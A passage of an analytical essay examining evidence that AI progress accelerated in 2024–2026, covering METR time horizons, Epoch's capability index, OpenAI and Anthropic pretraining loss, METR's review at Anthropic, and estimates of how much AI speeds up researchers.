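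Ge and colleagues point out that the two curves aren't directly comparable because they were fitted to minimise different errors. They measured error in minutes, so a ten-minute miss counts the same for a 160-minute horizon as for a five-minute one. The early models, with horizons of seconds or a few minutes, therefore have almost no influence on their curve. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Ge and colleagues succeeded in their aim of showing how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. They offered no forecast of their own and say that continued exponential growth is plausible.

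### Ways to find a bend that isn't there

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date. With the newer suite, METR got doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would starting the measurement just after a slow stretch. A trend that starts with GPT-4 also includes most of the easy stretch that Fithian found in METR's tasks. Estimates from very short windows are even less reliable. For the six months to February 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days, which would mean 260-fold growth in a year, compared with about eightfold at METR's 122.6 days.

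The ECI rose unevenly before the bend, and most slowly after GPT-4. In the scores Epoch AI published with its breakpoint analysis, the record rose by almost 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, by 7 in the following year, and by only 1.5 in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the bend. The rate of "8 points a year" is an average over these three periods. If the analysis started with GPT-4, the later speed-up would look far larger than 1.85 times. The scores for the oldest models are the least reliable, but the researchers report that leaving out everything before 2023 does not substantially change their conclusions.

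More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company releases a model once a year, its best public model is six months old on average. If it releases one every three months, the average age is six weeks. The switch makes the best public model about four and a half months more up to date, even if research hasn't sped up. Epoch AI allowed for this in one version of its data by drawing a straight line from each record to the next, instead of holding the score flat until a new model beat it, and still found an acceleration. But more releases also mean more chances for a lucky score to set a record, and changing how the points are joined doesn't correct for that.

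Developers also get better at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. METR recalculated time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. With a doubling time of four months, that is three months of progress. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of research-engineering tasks that involve optimising something, such as the training of a small language model. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at one of these tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at optimisation in general. The estimate can therefore change a lot without anyone cheating when a model improves at one type of work, because the suite has few long tasks of other types.

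The most serious limitation is that all three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming tasks, so they are not independent evidence. Naam reports that on OpenAI's internal work, the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. Four months is short, but the slower growth is some reason not to assume that all AI capabilities sped up by the same factor in 2024.

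### A faster line or a temporary boost

The simplest interpretation of the reasoning split is that AI progress sped up once, in 2024, and has continued at a steady rate since. If so, forecasters should extend the newer trend line without assuming further acceleration. This interpretation requires fewer assumptions than a curve that keeps steepening, and Epoch AI's test gives no clear reason to prefer that curve.

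Other forecasters think the faster trend is temporary. In 2024, reinforcement learning used a small share of the computation in training, so developers could multiply it without adding much to the total. If pretraining uses 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning uses 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 units to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. At that point reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget, and if its growth caused the faster trend, progress should slow towards its old rate.

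A temporary speedup would have lasting effects. If the time horizon doubled every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, it would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. That lead equals two years of progress at the old pace, and it would remain after growth slowed. Forecasters who made this argument early in 2026 expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

By the summer of 2025, it looked unlikely that the boost would come in one large jump. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that a rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour horizons by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, a noticeable but fairly smooth speed-up.

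The 2026 results count most against the S-curve. Ge and colleagues' curve has its inflection point in June 2025, when the best horizons were between one and a half and two hours. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so theirs levels off at three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in their data, had an estimated horizon of nearly five hours. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are entirely above the ceiling.

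Their more elaborate model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies an S-curve for base models, with an inflection point in November 2024, by one for reasoning, with an inflection point in June 2026. Under this model, growth stays exponential only as long as developers keep finding new methods to replace those that have levelled off. We can't use the time horizon to check whether reasoning passed its inflection point in June, because by then METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models properly.

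The slowdown predicted by the temporary-boost argument has not appeared, though the argument has not been refuted. If growth had returned to a 7-month doubling time after Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the best horizon in early May 2026 would have been about 9 hours, compared with about 14 hours at a 4-month doubling time. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but its interval started at 8.5, so this one measurement doesn't quite rule out the old rate. Cotra had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, according to Newsroom America, METR's updated chart still showed exponential growth on some tasks. This evidence counts against forecasts of a slowdown during 2026, but it is too early to judge forecasts of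 one in 2027.

The steady faster line has therefore done best on public measures, but there are signs of a second bend. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this is relative to the twelve months before October 2025. That period was already on the steeper line. METR's figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also broken from its trend, but Techkoll (2026) reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* that the ECI and METR's index, the MCI, show no such break.

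## Pretraining loss as a second measure

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in 2024 and 2025, while the ECI was rising at its faster rate. The loss then began falling several times faster in early 2026. Anyone dating the acceleration therefore has to decide how much progress a fall in loss represents.

### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", and does the same for the other words. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

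L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 25%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss L, which is their average, is 1.46. A better model that gives "chocolate" 50% and the other words the same probabilities has a loss of 1.23. Perplexity, e^L, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, here 4.3 for the first model and 3.4 for the second. Its inverse, e^(−L), is the typical probability the model gives to the right token, here 23% and 29%. OpenAI reports L and calls it log-perplexity.

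Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a computer can store a token in fewer bits if the model gave it a higher probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly training a compressor on a huge amount of data and then "harnessing" the resulting intelligence. On this view, better compression is the most basic kind of progress in AI.

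Loss avoids several problems that benchmarks have. Even a very weak model has a loss, and a slightly better model has a slightly lower one. Nobody has to write tasks, pay experts to complete them or decide which attempts count as cheating. Every token of the test text adds a little evidence, so the result doesn't depend on a few very long tasks. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

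### The break in OpenAI's data

AI companies usually keep their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026 because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. None of them would cross these limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. Such an agreement requires a shared measure, and Pachocki judged that having one mattered more than hiding OpenAI's position from competitors.

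OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. A model with a loss of 0.76 would compress the same code to a file 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 would. OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.76 with its first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

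*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, for METR) fits two lines to pretraining loss over time, with a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, its successor a year later would give it 41% at the earlier rate and 47% at the later rate. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model from November.

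As with the ECI, the existence of the break is more certain than its size. Techkoll reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The data include only 13 models, so only a handful can fall after the breakpoint.

The slow line before 2026 also averages two quite different periods. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Then it stopped falling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at about 0.876. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, is close to GPT-4.5, so part of the 2026 fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached.

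### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The loss drops sharply at the November model, which also scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on overall capability.

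According to Techkoll's account of an update to METR's analysis, Anthropic's pretraining loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's was already falling steadily, which makes a speedup at Anthropic less noticeable.

The two companies' figures can't go on one chart. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Even that comparison is probably rough, because the same improvement in a model could lower its loss more on one company's code than on the other's. Comparing each company's recent slope with its own earlier one is safer. By that measure, both curves suggest that pretraining progress sped up during 2026, but only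 OpenAI's suggests anything like a sevenfold change.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Testers measure the loss of the raw model, before reinforcement learning, so the measure leaves out everything that later training adds. It also gives no credit for reasoning at length before answering. This matters a great deal for OpenAI's models. The scores below are on Anthropic's AECI:

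| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the right token | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The record on the public ECI has risen by about 15.5 points a year since 2024, and at that rate 22 points is about 17 months of progress. Loss can also rank two models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

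OpenAI's products became far better at mathematics and programming between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but a forecaster who watched only the company's pretraining loss would have seen almost no progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* mentions a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Both this acceleration and the ECI's breakpoint in April 2024 fall in the middle of the plateau in OpenAI's loss. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models.

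In 2026 the mismatch is in the opposite direction. If the ECI had also started to rise seven times faster in February, its record score by late November would have been about 70 points above the old trend. That is more than three times the gap between GPT-4o and o3, and it would have been obvious. A smaller acceleration is harder to rule out, because a 50% increase in the rate would have added only about six points, which is within the uncertainty of a typical frontier model's score.

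On 5 December, METR researchers suggested an explanation in a note that METR says was reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even if the underlying model hardly improves. The balance between these two kinds of improvement has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Both the ECI and METR's own index let models write at length.

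This could hide a break. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an index rises by 15 points every year. In 2025, 13 points come from better use of output tokens and 2 from better pretraining. In 2026, 6 come from output tokens and 9 from pretraining. The loss curve bends sharply between the two years, but the index keeps rising at the same rate. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, pretraining progress sped up just as gains from reasoning slowed down, and overall progress stayed about as fast as before.

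How much progress comes from outside pretraining? Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from two things, the loss of its base model and its release date:

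ECI = a + b × loss + c × date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain in ECI among models with equal losses, is an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so ECI at a given loss rose about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90.

The 6.9 points describe all 19 models, while the 13.3 points describe only the record-setters, so the figures don't split progress cleanly in half between pretraining and everything else. The date also stands in for anything that improved between 2025 and 2026, including developers' skill at preparing models for the kinds of test that make up the ECI. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. For GPT-4o and o3, training after the base model accounted for nearly all of the gain, but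 its share has probably been much smaller since February.

### Doubts about the break

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set of code is small, which makes each loss less precise. But all the models predict the same tokens, and a passage that is unusually hard for one is likely to be hard for the others, so differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. Random error from a small sample could easily produce a gap as small as the one between 0.904 and 0.902, but it is less likely to produce a fall from 0.90 to below 0.8 across several models.

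A bigger worry is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that two equally capable models can have very different losses if their tokenizers differ. Suppose the negative logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a file sum to 360. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 400 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If it cuts the file into 360 longer tokens, the loss is 1.00, although the model predicts the file equally well.

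OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into just 2% fewer tokens, it would hide an improvement of about 0.018, most of a year's progress at the old rate. The plateau after GPT-4 would then be partly an artifact of the tokenizer change, and the later speed-up would be less than sevenfold. However, a change in 2024 can't explain a steep fall that began in 2026. Ivanov avoids the problem by adjusting the losses so that they don't depend on the tokenizer.

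The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. One version of this criticism is that OpenAI tested its models on code, which developers have emphasized more in recent training. A model trained on more code would predict code better without necessarily predicting anything else better. Raschka also thinks some gains in pretraining may come from deciding how much code to include.

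Ivanov measured the open-weight models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and the 52% estimate hardly changed with the choice of text. This is decent evidence that code is a reasonable test of language models in general. It may not hold for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's training mix could have shifted more abruptly than those of the open-weight developers. OpenAI could answer most of the criticism by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

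There is also no natural way to convert loss into units of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not in proportion to it. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, a fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.7 would remove half of the rest. Equal drops in loss could therefore mean increasingly large gains in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which losses.

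The missing unit matters less for the break than for its consequences. Converting loss to any other smooth scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the breakpoint by the same number, because the loss is the same at that moment, so their ratio stays at 7.1. A change of scale can bend a straight line gradually, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. However, 13 points are too few to tell whether the data contain a true corner or a more gradual curve that two lines happen to fit well.

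Even a real break in the loss trend need not mean that research sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, the company solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model code-named Spud, which it finished around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud in similar terms. OpenAI then did a few larger training runs, using computing power it had not been able to use before.

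Catching up on a backlog of research can make loss fall faster than the research itself advances. For example, research might lower loss by a steady 0.05 a year, with none of it reaching a finished model for two years. If the company then releases the whole backlog within six months, along with that half-year's new work, the loss falls by 0.125, a rate of 0.25 a year, which is five times the pace of the research. The similar losses of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 fit this account, as does the steadier curve at Anthropic, which had no such plateau to recover from. gw treats catching up as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certainly true.

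Mowshowitz disagrees with that emphasis and takes the data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating. The catch-up account can't explain Anthropic's apparent bend, since OpenAI's recovery from its own failures wouldn't speed up progress at another company. It also implies that OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. That slowdown had not happened by November, when the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model was a further step below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

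## Finding the cause of a faster trend

Catching up is only one possible cause of a faster trend, and its effect ends when the developer draws level with its rivals. A developer might also be using more computation, have found a new method, or have started to get substantial help from AI with AI research. Extra computation speeds up progress only while training budgets grow faster than before, and money and chips limit how long that can last. A new method stops adding speed once developers have exploited it, as *METR Time Horizons* expects of reinforcement learning.

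Of the possible causes, only AI help with research reinforces itself, because better models let researchers build the next models sooner, and those models then help even more. This effect can still be weak. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, growing help from AI may only keep progress steady.

All four causes raise scores on the same benchmarks, so investigators can't identify the cause from a steeper line alone. They have to look at how much computation the developer used, how many people it employed and how much faster those people worked.

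### Four kinds of evidence in spring 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd then looked for the start of such a loop in benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power.

On Anthropic's AECI, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. Outsiders estimated that it was roughly on the existing trend on the public ECI. A reader replied that both results used the same data, because the outsiders had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models as well. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, so a model that only caught up would look like an acceleration compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but not compared with all companies' models.

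Todd thought that a fluke or catching up was one of the two most plausible explanations. The other was an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. A jump of that kind brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. Kaplan wrote in a December post that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates have usually been too high. This weakens the second explanation a little, though Mythos could be an exception.

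The jump might also have come from a general skill at planning and correcting errors, which would carry over from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months. Or AI help might have made Anthropic's research three times as fast, but Todd thought the productivity gains were too small for that. In a survey of 18 researchers at Anthropic, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic's staff said that Opus 4.6 had made them twice as productive (the median answer) and that Mythos made them four times as productive (the geometric mean). Todd preferred the outside estimate of 1.6 times. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace.

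Revenue growth suggested an acceleration, but Anthropic's growing share of total revenue could explain much of it. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. Todd thought the company could not sustain that rate because there wasn't enough computing power to serve the customers.

The price of that computing power is a less familiar indicator: if AI workers become more productive, the chips that run them should become more valuable. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour, and Todd estimated that one chip could run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. An American office worker costs about $50 an hour, so the rental price could rise a lot if AI became a real substitute. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before the review. The rise could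 reflect an acceleration or a burst of demand for coding products such as Claude Code, and Todd concluded that it was too early to tell.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then examined evidence that Todd could not see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

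The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. But they did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. This let them put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR published its assessment on 5 November, with these estimates of the speed-up:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
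|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, is longer than the twelve months Cotra describes but falls almost entirely after the ECI's 2024 breakpoint.

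The 95% interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Most of the analyses that gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 fitted the data about equally well but differed in their assumptions about the spread of task difficulty. The same kind of assumption affects distances on the public ECI.

Unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only public models could read Mythos as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. But the internal models continue the steeper trend, and including the latest of them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

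The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret, and METR offers two explanations for why it is lower than 1.9. The AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case part of the later rise is not real and 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, rival companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. That could make their earlier progress look too fast, and 1.4 would then be too low for Anthropic. Unusually slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 would also inflate its speed-up, which was Todd's worry about catching up.

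METR's overall judgement of about 2 times also rests on evidence other than the AECI. Most, but not all, of the team accepted this judgement. It applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on those tasks matches progress on wider work.

### How much METR attributes to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, one simple reading is that AI adds 0.8 times the earlier pace, so progress without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier pace. AI would add only 0.24 times the earlier pace if the overall pace has risen 1.3-fold, and 1.6 times if it has tripled. AI's contribution is even less certain than the speed-up because it also depends on the 80% figure, which is a subjective estimate.

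METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the faster trend. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

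AI mostly assisted people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying they could help other developers go faster. So readers can't see whether algorithms improved twice as fast, or which stages of training gained most. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

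Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's August Risk Report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Because both organisations used Anthropic's data, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would be.

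The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at a doubling attributable to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the November findings show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

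### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument starts from effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is training computation and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its value. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add. Suppose algorithms and computation each add one unit a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computation still adds one, algorithms have to add three, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as before.

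The multiple depends on how much algorithms contributed at the start. If their share of earlier progress was s, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall pace on their own. The multiple is 3 when s is 50% and 2.25 when s is 80%. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, and widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for a smaller speed-up or a smaller contribution from AI. Kaplan wrote in a December post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which would point to the lower part of the range. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written when AI help was weaker, gives a guess of around 60% to 80% for s.

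The next step is from algorithms to people. Researchers improve algorithms by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need computation. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for output that depends on several inputs. With labour L and computation for experiments X equally important,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.5 × X^0.5

If X grows no faster than before, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the speed-up in labour. Doubling that rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9. If algorithms account for 80% of progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.25 times as fast, which takes 2.25², or about 5, times the labour.

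Here is the same calculation in the other direction, for several possible gains in labour:

| Labour uplift | Algorithmic progress | Total progress if algorithms' share is 50% | Total progress if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |
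| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 3 times |

Cotra then raises the requirement to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. As an invented example, suppose research labour must grow by half for every unit of algorithmic progress to keep the pace steady, and hiring supplies this growth when the pace is one unit a year. At three units a year, labour must grow by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, each year. Hiring still supplies only a factor of 1.5, so the help from AI must become 2.25 times as large within the year to maintain that pace.

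Cotra compares a researcher with a tenfold uplift in this sense to one who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and does everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. That is a bigger gain than going from one researcher to ten, because ten people have to coordinate and so don't get ten times as much done.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the true speed-up is METR's 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI raised total progress by 32% of its earlier rate. With equal shares for algorithms and computation, algorithms would need to improve 1.64 times as fast, and the labour uplift would fall from 9 to about 2.7, which is still a large productivity gain but much easier to believe.

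### What researchers report

Informal polls at Anthropic seem to support the higher figure. In October, staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack on how much the strongest internal model sped up their work. The average answer was about 12 times. Cotra is surprised by how closely this matches the estimate of 10. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its earlier research gives good reasons for caution.

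In early 2025, METR randomly assigned open-source software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Yet just after doing the work, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer models. Developers from the original study finished about 18% sooner with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% sooner, but neither difference was statistically significant. The true speedups may be much larger, because developers who benefited most from AI were less willing to do tasks without it, so the tasks with the largest gains tended to drop out of the experiment. The experiment had been METR's best way to check self-reports, and this problem made it unreliable as AI became useful.

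Survey results also depend on whether people are asked about their speed, as in the Slack polls, or about the value of their work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but their median estimate of the change in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who finishes low-priority tasks ten times faster, including many that nobody would otherwise have done, can truthfully report a huge speed-up without producing much more of value.

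Anthropic's formal surveys have had problems too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk. It objected to the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines productivity uplift more clearly. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic valued having its AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour that passed, equally well but without AI. Few people answering a quick poll would have this comparison in mind. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, an AI safety research group, thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview provided a fourfold uplift.

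### What researchers produce

Records of work avoid the problem of faulty memory. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, where models try to speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But this kind of task suits AI far better than deciding which experiment to run, because it has a clear target and can be scored quickly.

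Code is the most detailed record. Anthropic's staff merged, or added to the company's shared code, 2.5 times as much per person in the last quarter of 2025 as in earlier years. The figure rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR whose assumptions some colleagues dispute, works out what this implies for research as a whole. If researchers once spent a share β of their time coding, and now produce M times as much code but do everything else at the same speed, the uplift is

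U = M^β

With β at a half and M at 8, U is about 2.8.

This simple formula assumes that code can substitute for other work to a particular degree. In practice, doubling the code may be nearly useless without more thinking and planning, or it may replace some of that work. Kwa tries a wide range of degrees of substitution and gets an uplift of roughly 2.6 to 3.1. The range is narrow because the amount of code is already evidence of its value, since sensible researchers would not have produced eight times as much if the extra code were nearly useless. In the extreme case where coding and other work must stay in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because the other work already took half of the working day.

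That is decent evidence against the strictest version of the view that non-coding work is a bottleneck, but only if researchers spend their time sensibly. Kwa has some doubts because AI tends to write more lines for the same function, people at METR generate tools they barely need, and coding with AI is fun. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from METR's early trial, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5 for coding alone. Faster reading, writing and analysis would raise this. For example, a 1.3-fold gain on everything except code would raise an uplift of 2.8 to 3.2.

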